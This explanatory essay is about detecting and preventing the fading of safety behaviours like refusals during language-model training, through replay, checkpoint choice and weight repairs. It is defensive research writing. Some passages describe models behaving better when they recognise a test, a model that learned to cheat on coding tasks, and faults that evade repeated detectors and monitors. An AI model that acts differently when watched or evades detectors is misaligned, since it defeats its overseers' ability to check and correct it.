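Someone about to release the later checkpoint should use the first row, because users will get that exact model, which answers 9% of harmful requests. Someone who plans to continue training needs the last two rows to judge whether the drop will last.

### Measuring the noise

The developer can estimate checkpoint variation from a stretch of training where nothing important seems to be changing. Suppose the scores there have a standard deviation of 3.1 points, and sampling 500 requests accounts for 0.9 points. Checkpoint variation is then √(3.1² − 0.9²), or about 3 points.

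Heineman and colleagues define a benchmark's noise similarly, as the standard deviation of its scores over the last checkpoints divided by their mean. They also trained 20 one-billion-weight models that differed only in starting weights or data order. Benchmarks with noisy final checkpoints tended to vary more between these runs, so one run gives a rough idea of which tests are unreliable. These were ordinary benchmarks, which vary far less than the tests on which Olmo 3's scores swung.

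The choice of measurement can reduce noise. When Heineman and colleagues scored a coding benchmark by the probability of the correct answer instead of by whether the program worked, the signal-to-noise ratio rose from 2.0 to 41.8. For refusals, the developer could record the probability that the model begins with a refusal. That measure would not detect models that refuse at first and then comply, so the developer should still judge whole answers.

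Using the same requests at both checkpoints also helps, because differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose that 30 of the 500 requests switch from refused to answered and five switch the other way. The net fall is still 5 points, but the standard error is about 1.2 points instead of 1.6. Reusing the requests reduces only sampling error, not the variation between checkpoints.

Paraphrases add less information than new questions. Kaplan used 30 questions on each of two subjects, with six wordings of each question, and found that the similarity between wordings multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. If the variance also tripled for the 500 requests, the first row's standard error would rise to 2.7 points and z would fall to 1.9.

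Kaplan also checked the noise directly by asking each version of a model every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the two sets of scores from the same version typically differed by about 3 points. The AI judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding more questions would have improved precision more than a better judge would have.

A result of "no change" needs to be reported with the smallest drop the test could reliably detect. Kaplan reports the smallest drop that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. With 500 requests per checkpoint, and counting only sampling error, that is about 4.3 points here, so the developer could easily miss a real drop of 2 points.

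Detecting rare failures takes much larger tests. If a model fails on none of 300 independent requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a model with that rate would pass all 300 about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). When there are no failures, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3 divided by the number of requests, so ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

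### Score each behaviour and each setting separately

An overall score can stay almost the same while one behaviour declines sharply. In Kaplan's preliminary run, harmful medical training lowered the average score across seven kinds of behaviour by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. The score for turning down unnecessary resources or influence fell by about 18 points in the same run, and by 12 in a later test with new questions.

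The model's settings can hide even more. When it reasoned before answering, Qwen3.5-9B trained on 75% harmful data scored within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower. Allowing just 256 tokens of reasoning removed about four-fifths of the difference. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so developers should test every setting users might encounter.

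Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, may have mainly changed the model's direct answers. Reasoning might also let the original safety training take effect. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and it tested only one model, with nine billion weights.

### Signals that may move first

The model's internal activity changed steadily with the share of harmful data, even where its reasoned answers stayed the same. Developers would like to use such signals as an early warning because testing behaviour at every checkpoint is expensive.

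Kaplan took these readings with a method from Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They first gave a model instructions that express a trait, such as honesty, and instructions that express its opposite. The difference between the model's average activations (the numbers it computes internally) in the two cases defines a trait direction, d. At each later checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and calculated

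shift = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d

where h̄ₖ is the average activation at checkpoint k and h̄₀ is the average before fine-tuning. They did this for seven traits every ten training steps. A statistical model then used the seven shifts to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

On three kinds of training data that the trait monitor had not seen, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. A monitor based on the training loss missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. However, the trait monitor rarely gave advance warning: in 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and afterwards four times. It is mainly a low-compute way to decide when to run the full behavioural test.

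Harmless training can also change the readings substantially. In Kaplan's experiment, training on correct medical advice shifted Qwen's power-seeking reading without a corresponding loss of good behaviour, and this shift was about twice the additional shift from harmful content. Readings from two runs that differed only in their seed could differ by about 20% of the full shift. A developer therefore needs a matched harmless run to interpret a reading.

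The monitor also needs recalibrating when the training changes. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. When they trained all the weights instead, it missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On a larger Qwen model, its standard version missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16% afterward. The monitor also failed on models that were misaligned at the start, and recalibration did not fix that.

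One reason for missed alarms could be that different training methods move different directions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt activated a misaligned persona in a 32-billion-weight model by adding weights and training them on insecure code. Training all the weights on the same data did not activate it. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that shifts in such directions correlate strongly with changes in behaviour, and that supervised fine-tuning moves the directions while RL with automatically checked answers largely preserves them. Nghiem and colleagues did not test their monitor on RL.

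A change in one behaviour may also be an early sign of a change in another. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on flawed medical or mathematical data and tested it every two steps. In the medical runs, invented facts increased before malicious answers did. In the mathematical runs, the score for invented facts rose above 60 out of 100 while malicious answers stayed near zero, so using invented facts as a warning would have produced a false alarm.

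The length of the warning is uncertain. The abstract of *Emergent Misalignment* gives a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints, but the slides place the first malicious answers in the medical runs at steps 14 to 16. With a checkpoint every two steps, the lead could be eight checkpoints at most. Flawed answers also directly teach a model to state falsehoods, so it is unsurprising that this symptom came first.

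A third approach is to look for patterns in whole training runs. Hu, Chen and colleagues (*Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, 2023) trained small networks on several tasks, with 40 seeds per task, and recorded 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a few unobserved states and estimates the probability of moving between states.

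In training on a task that involved adding numbers and taking the remainder, some runs went directly from the first state to the one where they generalised, while others passed through extra states and took longer. The researchers related the time spent in each state to how long the run took to learn, but they used complete runs and say the result is not a forecast. To apply this method to a fading behaviour, a developer would also need many comparable runs that had lost the behaviour, which nobody has for a large language model.

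An early signal can precede an improvement as well as a decline. *Feature Lottery?* (2026) describes an internal measure in an image network that changed about eight epochs (passes through the data) before accuracy did. In one experiment accuracy then fell, and in another it rose. Each condition had only one seed, so the lead time could differ in other runs.

### Train a copy before committing the original

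A developer can test more directly whether a behaviour will survive the next training stage by running a trial continuation, in which a copy of the checkpoint is trained on the data planned for that stage, with the planned learning rate and method. A second copy, trained for equally long on neutral data, shows how much of the behaviour further training would remove anyway. If the refusal rate starts at 96% and ends at 78% on the planned data and 95% on the neutral data, the planned data account for 17 of the 18 percentage points lost.

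Tests on the original checkpoint can't replace this trial. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes two copies of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. One copy was trained on another 500 million tokens of web text and the other on 500 million tokens of safety data. After identical fine-tuning, checkpoints with matching scores for refusals, instruction following and general ability still responded differently to the same further training.

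The trial should start from the exact checkpoint the developer intends to use, because results can differ between checkpoints. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports similar dependencies among benchmarks when training continued from steps 100,000 and 1,000,000 of an OLMo 2 model. But the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code changed direction between Olmo 3 checkpoints.

A very short trial is of little use because it can't show whether later training steps will push the model in the same direction. The Olmo 3 checkpoints barely changed in one step, but small changes can accumulate. If each step lowers the log-odds of refusal by 0.001, the first step reduces a refusal rate of 96% to 95.996%, a change no practical test could detect. After 5,000 such steps, the log-odds have fallen by 5 and the rate is about 14%. If the steps instead pushed in random directions, the log-odds would typically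 change by only about 0.07, and the rate by a fraction of a percentage point.

The decline may also be sudden. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which models stayed stable for several steps and then failed rapidly. The developer should therefore test the copy at several points and, if possible, train it for the whole of the next stage. A full run is more realistic for post-training than for pretraining, which usually takes much longer. A shorter trial can show that the planned data destroy a behaviour, but can't guarantee that the behaviour will survive the full stage.

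### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave better when it recognises that someone is testing it. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested. Larger models also appear to be better at recognising tests.

The main danger in tracking a behaviour is that how often the model recognises a test changes between checkpoints. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful requests whether or not it recognises a test. Further training lowers its refusal rate to 80% on requests it doesn't recognise as tests, but it now recognises half the test requests and refuses all of those. The test score is still 90%, so the developer sees no decline.

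Kaplan looked for this problem by having AI judges rate how much each question resembled a test. The average rating was 6 on a scale of 1 to 7, but among the self-interest questions, those that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the rest. When Kaplan put 100 examples of harmful advice in the prompt, the original Qwen model mentioned tests on 75% of questions, yet its answers were about as well aligned as when the examples were correct. These results give some reassurance about accidental drift in small models, but not about a model that deliberately behaves well during tests.

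A developer can measure both recognition and the behaviour at each checkpoint, and add requests drawn unpredictably from real use. If scores hold on obvious tests but fall on realistic requests, the obvious tests are no longer a good guide. Internal readings can also help because they do not depend on the model's answers, though they have the calibration problems described above.

### When training has covered the test

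A test also stops working if its questions, or close variants, get into the training data, because the model may learn the expected answers without learning the behaviour. Kaplan cites an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat on coding tasks. Safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

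The developer should hold back a second set of questions and write new ones from time to time. A model that scores 96% on the old questions and 84% on equally difficult new ones has probably learned something specific to the old set. The new questions should differ in format as well as wording, because the problem that MacDiarmid and colleagues found would not appear in a fresh set of chat questions.

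Choosing checkpoints by their test scores causes a milder version of the same problem, even if no test question enters training. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true refusal rate of 80%, and the developer tests each on a separate set of 500 requests. The highest score will be about 3 points above the true rate on average, by luck. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on the sealed set corrects this.

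### Does the middle of training predict the end?

Tracking a behaviour during training helps a developer predict the finished model only if the model's state midway affects the outcome. Training is path-dependent if its outcome depends on the route it took, including what the network learned early. If the data and objective always lead to the same outcome, the developer can learn nothing from a midway test that they couldn't learn from an earlier finished run.

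Suppose the hotel trains ten models that differ only in their random seed. Midway through training, five copy the breakfast time from the sheet and five answer with the stored 7. The table shows three possible outcomes at the end of training.

| What decides the outcome | Final copiers among the five that copied midway | Final copiers among the other five | Value of the midway test |
|---|---|---|---|
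| The strategy each model has midway | 5 | 0 | High |
| The data and objective alone | 0 | 0 | None |
| Chance late in training | 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 | Little or none |

In the third row, different outcomes across seeds show that training is sensitive to chance, but the event that decides a run's outcome may come after the midway test. Justifying midway testing therefore requires evidence that scores persist within a run and that runs differ.

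When training is not path-dependent, midway tests don't help predict the outcome, but they can still show that a checkpoint is safe to use now or reveal when a behaviour disappears. A behaviour that the objective always favours will pass both midway and at the end, but the midway result still adds no information about the outcome.

The evidence varies by task and network. In the 2023 Omniglot experiments, in-context learning faded with both seeds, so a good score midway through training was misleading. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes early in training made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity diminished rapidly. This is a reason to test after the early phase, when a run's course may be more settled. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image networks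 on the same tasks in opposite orders, then gave them the same further training. In 16 of 20 pairs, the networks ended with similar behaviour, but their internals still differed and they disagreed on about 3% of predictions.

In large models, a difference between checkpoints partway through pretraining can persist after post-training, even when scores swing from one checkpoint to the next. Wen and colleagues chose two Olmo 3 checkpoints, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on their tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did poorly. After the same general post-training, the earlier checkpoint scored 53% on resisting attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer, and the later one scored 21%. The earlier checkpoint also did better than the final pretraining checkpoint. The tests during pretraining therefore gave information about later behaviour, although a good score at one checkpoint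 did not predict the score at the next.

The design of the network can also change how much runs differ. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, all 40 runs of a standard image network followed the same sequence of states, but the runs varied when the researchers removed two components that stabilise training. A finding about path dependence in one system therefore may not apply to another. If a developer can train a smaller model to completion several times, comparing the runs' midway and final scores gives a first estimate of path dependence, which the developer can then check with a trial continuation of the large model.

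## Choose how to keep or restore the behaviour

Once tests or a trial continuation show that a behaviour is fading, the developer can change the training, go back to an earlier checkpoint or repair the finished model. The best choice depends on why the behaviour fades, because a remedy for overwriting may not help with a transient behaviour. Some remedies are available only to developers who can repeat pretraining.

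### Replay old examples

The simplest remedy for overwriting is replay, which means mixing examples from an earlier training stage into a later one. A hotel that fine-tunes a chat model on questions about rooms could add some harmful requests, paired with refusals, to its training data. Any training step that weakens refusals would then raise the loss on those examples, and later steps would strengthen them again.

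In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) pretrained three-billion-parameter language models, fine-tuned them on 300,000 conversations and then trained them on 60,000 chemistry examples. The chemistry training raised the attack success rate on direct harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. When they mixed 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning into the chemistry data, every model ended at about 2%. Replaying these examples also prevented most of the decline in the models' scores on tests of values.

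The safety examples made up about 5% of the data and appeared throughout the chemistry training, so the experiment shows that replay can prevent the loss of a behaviour. In the earlier experiments, between one and fifty similar examples brought refusals back, which is evidence that such examples can also repair a model afterwards.

The choice of examples matters most when there are few of them. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) describes experiments in which Pham, Thalanki and colleagues added safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions. They compared four kinds of example, including helpful answers to harmless requests, and found that refusals of harmful requests worked best. They then chose these refusals evenly from different categories of harm. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, for requests that use tricks to get round refusals. Without any safety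 examples, it was about 58%.

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals from every category |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 46.9 |
| 150 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| 250 | 14.4 | 11.9 |
| 500 | 8.7 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

With careful selection, increasing the number of examples from 50 to 500 cut the attack success rate by 39 percentage points, while adding another 500 cut it by less than two. With 500 or more examples, the advantage of careful selection was no larger than the variation between repeated draws. The main model was apparently a Llama 2 without chat training, so these figures partly measure how well the examples teach refusals for the first time. Careful selection also lowered harmfulness scores in chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen.

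Too many safety examples can make a model refuse harmless requests. Pham and colleagues found that these refusals increased with the number of examples. The hotel's model might decline to explain how to kill bedbugs because the question resembles a request to hurt someone.

### Copy the old answers or the old model

Over-refusal also depends on what the model learns from the replayed examples. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, compared two ways of using the same 500 examples. They fine-tuned chat models on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples of each task, and replayed the 500 examples every time. Of these, 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless ones that sounded suspicious. The training loss was

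L = L_task + β L_answers + α L_match

L_answers is the model's loss on prewritten answers, which refuse the harmful requests and help with the harmless ones. L_match measures how far the model's scores for possible next tokens have moved from the original model's. Setting β or α to 0 removes one of these terms. The table shows how Mistral 7B differed from the original model after all three tasks, averaged over task orders.

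| What the model learned from the replayed examples | Change in ASR | Change in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Prewritten answers | −51.1 points | +53.4 points |
| The original model's scores | −5.4 points | +5.1 points |

A fall of 51 points is possible only because the original Mistral complied with more than half of the harmful requests. The prewritten refusals taught it to refuse requests it used to answer, whereas matching the original model mostly preserved its behaviour, including its faults. Using both reduced the over-refusal but lost some of the safety gain.

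The over-refusal test uses harmless requests chosen to look dangerous, so ordinary users would see a much smaller effect. The increase is still striking because 30% of the replayed examples showed the model how to help with requests of this kind. Scores on the three tasks hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at those would have missed the increase.

A developer who is satisfied with the original model should start by matching its outputs. Prewritten refusals make more sense when the original was not safe enough, as long as the developer also tests the model on harmless requests. Without replay, the final attack success rate depended on the order of the tasks, and much of the variation appeared after the last task. Replay is therefore needed in every later training stage, including the final one.

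### Install the behaviour earlier

A behaviour might last longer if the model learns it during pretraining, alongside its knowledge of language. Minder and colleagues tested this by inserting short first-person comments into about a tenth of their pretraining documents. The comments judged each document by the principles of a constitution. One model saw them from the start of pretraining and another only in the final part. Both models learned from the same comments and then had the same fine-tuning.

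The early model followed the constitution more faithfully. It also chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Chemistry training weakened the values of both models, but the early model still did better.

Early training did not clearly protect refusals, though. Without replay, chemistry training raised the attack success rate for every model. Even before chemistry training, the model that saw the comments late resisted attacks at least as well as the one that saw them early. A developer who wants a model to keep refusing harmful requests still needs replay, no matter how early safety training began.

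The advantage on dilemmas was only about 4 points in a smaller model with less pretraining, so it may grow with scale. The advantage also depended on later fine-tuning in which the assistant answered in the same style as the comments. The researchers measured values by the probabilities the models gave to set answers, not by what they wrote freely, and did not test whether the values survive reinforcement learning (RL).

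Installing values this way takes a lot of compute. The researchers had another language model write comments for about 51 million documents, and a developer with a finished model would have to pretrain it again to use the method.

The best time to start is also uncertain. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data, such as refusals and harmful texts rewritten with warnings, at the start or after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, the later starts produced the safest models both before and after chat training. Models that saw only safe text throughout pretraining were the least safe before chat training, so removing harmful material was not enough.

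The results after harmless fine-tuning on mathematics are less clear. The paper's abstract favours starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining, but the caption to the relevant graph favours starting at 0% or 20%. Only a start at 20% fits both. A later start also means less safety data, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding a small amount of text about well-behaved AIs near the end of pretraining can work about as well as spreading ten times as much across the whole run. This would save a lot of money, but behaviour added late may be easier to lose.

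Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found such a loss. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,500 documents that promote concern for animals, and another on a similar number of questions and answers. They then fine-tuned both copies on unrelated instructions. The table shows the models' scores on a test of reasoning about animal welfare.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers | Lead |
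|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% | 36.4 points |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% | 6.2 points |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% | 0.5 points |

Most of the lead disappeared within the first 2,500 examples. After that, both scores rose, so the rest of the lead disappeared because the comparison model improved faster. The two copies had also received unequal amounts of training earlier, since the documents provided about 5.1 million relevant tokens and the questions and answers only 0.19 million.

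Despite the paper's title, this model had already been through chat training when it was trained on the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that this order may explain why their effect faded while the one in *Alignment Pretraining* lasted through later fine-tuning. In another of their experiments, an increase in compassion towards people survived further instruction training. Using alignment documents before RL also had mixed results, so developers should not rely on documents alone to preserve a value.

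### Make the rival strategy less useful

Replaying earlier training examples is unlikely to preserve a transient behaviour, because the training data already contain examples that the behaviour solves, and the model has found another way to solve them. More examples of the same kind would leave that other strategy just as useful. The developer has to change the task or the training so that the other strategy does worse. Weight decay and identical matching pictures had this effect in the Omniglot experiments.

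Anand and colleagues preserved small networks' ability to handle unfamiliar words by replacing all the token embeddings with random ones every 1,000 training steps. The networks could no longer rely on what they had stored about a word, so they had to work out its role from the sentence. With enough training, they handled unseen words almost perfectly.

Performance dropped after each reset, and the networks could not keep useful facts in their embeddings. The researchers therefore tried resetting the embeddings only in the first part of training. If they continued the resets for long enough, the networks later memorised common words while still using context for rare and unseen ones. If they stopped too soon, the networks kept this ability to use context only some of the time. Weight decay did not preserve the ability, although it had delayed the fading of ordinary in-context learning (ICL).

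A developer can also try a version of this on a finished model. Anand and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, for 2,000 steps. At each step they gave about 10% of the tokens random embeddings, then restored the original ones. The model became much better at logic puzzles containing an unseen token, but ordinary fine-tuning didn't produce this improvement. It is unknown whether resets would help when pretraining a large model.

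When a behaviour swings during training, the developer can steady it by choosing text that pushes the model in one direction. Wen and colleagues did this with Olmo 3, which swung between calculating sums and continuing the sequence of answers. They already knew which stretches of the original pretraining had pushed the model each way, so they took the new training text from one kind or the other. When they trained on randomly selected text, the behaviour kept swinging.

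This requires frequent tests throughout an earlier run and a record of which text the model was trained on at each point. Wen and colleagues also judged the result with the same test they had used to choose the text. They do not report whether other behaviours stabilised too.

### Go back to a better checkpoint

If a saved checkpoint still has the behaviour, the developer may be able to use that checkpoint instead of restoring the behaviour. The choice of checkpoint can also affect the results of later training. Of Wen and colleagues' two Olmo 3 checkpoints, the one from 4.5 trillion tokens scored 53% on resisting attacks and the one from 4.9 trillion scored 21%. After identical training on mathematics, the first also did better on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, scoring 36.3% compared with 29.8%.

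The earlier checkpoint also beat the final checkpoints of both pretraining and midtraining on these two measures. Going back to it meant losing the later training's improvement on tasks like those in the fine-tuning data. A developer has to decide whether better generalization is worth that loss.

Only a few checkpoints support this result. Wen and colleagues chose the first two because one was consistently good and the other consistently bad, then added some from nearby. The comparison does not show how often the same tests would pick the best checkpoint in another run. The 6.5-point gap on GPQA is also less certain than the 32-point gap in resisting attacks, because GPQA has only a few hundred questions.

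Choosing a checkpoint suits a behaviour that swings or fades late in a run. Averaging the weights of several checkpoints is a weaker alternative, since it reduced Olmo 3's swings without removing them. If a later training stage overwrote the behaviour, an older checkpoint still has it but lacks what that stage taught. The hotel could restore its model's refusals this way, but it would have to teach the model about its rooms again, this time with replay.

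### Protect refusals during fine-tuning

Another option is to restrict which parts of a model's internal activity fine-tuning can change. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, first identified a small set of directions in the original model's activity that are linked to refusal. They then added a penalty to the training loss:

L = L_task + λ‖Pδ‖²

Here δ is the change that fine-tuning makes to the internal state, P keeps only the part of that change along the refusal directions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a change has size 3 along a refusal direction and size 4 along an unrelated one, the penalty depends only on the 3. Training can still use the unrelated direction to learn the new task.

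As a stress test, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples. With ordinary LoRA fine-tuning, the attack success rate reached 68–75% on three sets of requests. With RefusalGuard, it was at most 3%. Two other protective methods reduced it to between 11% and 30%.

Another measure in the same experiments, which appears to be the share of answers with the highest harm score, was still 21–35% with RefusalGuard, compared with 66–69% with LoRA. These figures are hard to reconcile with an ASR of 3%, so a developer should read a sample of the answers before relying on the method.

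Protection also made the models worse at other tasks. On school mathematics, the protected Llama was 67% accurate, compared with 76% for the Llama trained with LoRA. For Gemma, the figures were 60% and 71%. Replay is therefore the better first choice for ordinary fine-tuning, where it has worked without much loss on the new task. Protection is more useful when the developer can't fully trust the new data.

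A developer should judge any protective method by the model's answers, not by how little its internal directions have moved, because preserving those directions does not guarantee safe behaviour. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments on Mistral, training on prewritten refusals moved the refusal direction further than matching did, yet produced a much lower attack success rate. In Llama, refusals learned from prewritten answers largely survived even when the researchers removed the direction they had measured.

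### Repair the weights without retraining

If the damage has already happened and the developer lacks suitable training data, a direct change to the weights may help. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, take a refusal direction from the original model and use it to strengthen refusals in the fine-tuned one. The direction is the difference between the original model's average activity on harmful and on harmless requests. Their method, SPECTRA, changes the output h of a layer to

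h′ = h + α (r · Πh) r

where r is the refusal direction and α is the strength of the repair. Π keeps only the part of the output that is most active on harmful requests. Suppose r · Πh is 5 for a request to forge a passport and 0.1 for a question about breakfast. With α at 0.02, the repair adds 0.1 units of the refusal direction to the forgery request and only 0.002 to the breakfast question. (The values are invented.)

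The researchers built this adjustment into the weights, so the model needs no extra program when it runs. They tested it on publicly available models that other developers had fine-tuned on medicine, law or finance. The table gives the ASR in per cent on harmful requests about each model's subject.

| Model | Subject | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Medicine | 28.8 | 11.6 |
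| Llama 2 7B | Law | 17.0 | 6.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Finance | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Medicine | 20.0 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Finance | 71.8 | 7.0 |

The gains were uneven. The finance test has 142 requests, so Llama's improvement amounts to two fewer harmful answers. Gemma's finance model improved most but lost 5 percentage points on a reading test.

Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.2 percentage points on average. The test used everyday instructions, which few models would refuse, so over-refusal may still have increased on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

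The developer also needs a copy of the original model and has to tune the strength of the repair for each fine-tuned model. In the medical Llama, the refusal signal had weakened in earlier layers, and the repair boosted it in a later layer. This compensates for the damage without undoing it, so further fine-tuning could weaken refusals again. If the developer has suitable safety examples and can still train the model, training it briefly on them is easier to set up.

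### Does repeated correction hide faults?

Most of these remedies depend on a test to detect when something is wrong. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal warn that developers who use the same test repeatedly will correct the faults it detects and leave the ones it misses. After many rounds, most of the remaining faults are ones the test can't detect.

Suppose each round of training introduces ten faults, and the developer repairs the eight that the test finds. After ten rounds, the model has 20 faults and a perfect score. Rewarding the model for passing the test can make the problem worse, because a training step can raise the score either by removing a fault or by making it harder for the test to detect.

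Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why this may not happen in practice. Repeated correction also removes systems that go wrong quickly, so the survivors tend to be more stable. They simulated 10,000 AI systems, each with its own probability of becoming misaligned and a fixed trait that determined whether a detector could catch it. At every step, they replaced the misaligned systems that the detector caught. The share of aligned systems fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so about as many were lost between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100.

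The loss was much faster when few of the systems were stable to begin with, so the simulation doesn't show that drift would always be slow enough to manage.

Evading a detector may also make a model less capable, for example if the model has to hide internal information from a lie detector that it also needs for its work. In a second simulation, a small loss of capability from evasion was enough to stop alignment from collapsing. Developers can also improve their detectors between rounds.

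There is little direct evidence either way. Clymer and colleagues trained two models on ordinary instructions and tested whether they would break the law to protect themselves. Llama 3 70B hardly changed, while GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so. The researchers conclude that steady drift probably either does not occur or is harmless in practice, but they do not rule it out for more capable systems.

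The objection is strongest when developers use the same test to guide every repair and to judge whether it worked. They can weaken the objection by keeping a separate set of tests that never influences training and by adding new kinds of test over time. In the invented example, a second test that found half of the 20 hidden faults would show that the perfect score was wrong. Replay also helps, because a behaviour that never fades needs fewer corrections.

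### Match the remedy to the fading

The table assumes that the developer can still change the training. Someone who has only the finished model can only repair it or find an older checkpoint. The row on RL is based mainly on the earlier experiments in which OpenAI rewarded beneficial traits, because none of the replay experiments described here used RL.

| Pattern of fading | First choice | Second choice |
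|---|---|---|
| Transient | Change the data or training so that the rival strategy does worse | Use a checkpoint from before the fade |
| Overwritten by fine-tuning | Replay old examples in every later stage | Repair with a few safety examples, or change the weights directly |
| Overwritten by RL | Include the behaviour in the reward | Return to the checkpoint before RL and change the tasks |
| Oscillating | Test neighbouring checkpoints and use one that does well on several tests | Choose training text that favours the behaviour |
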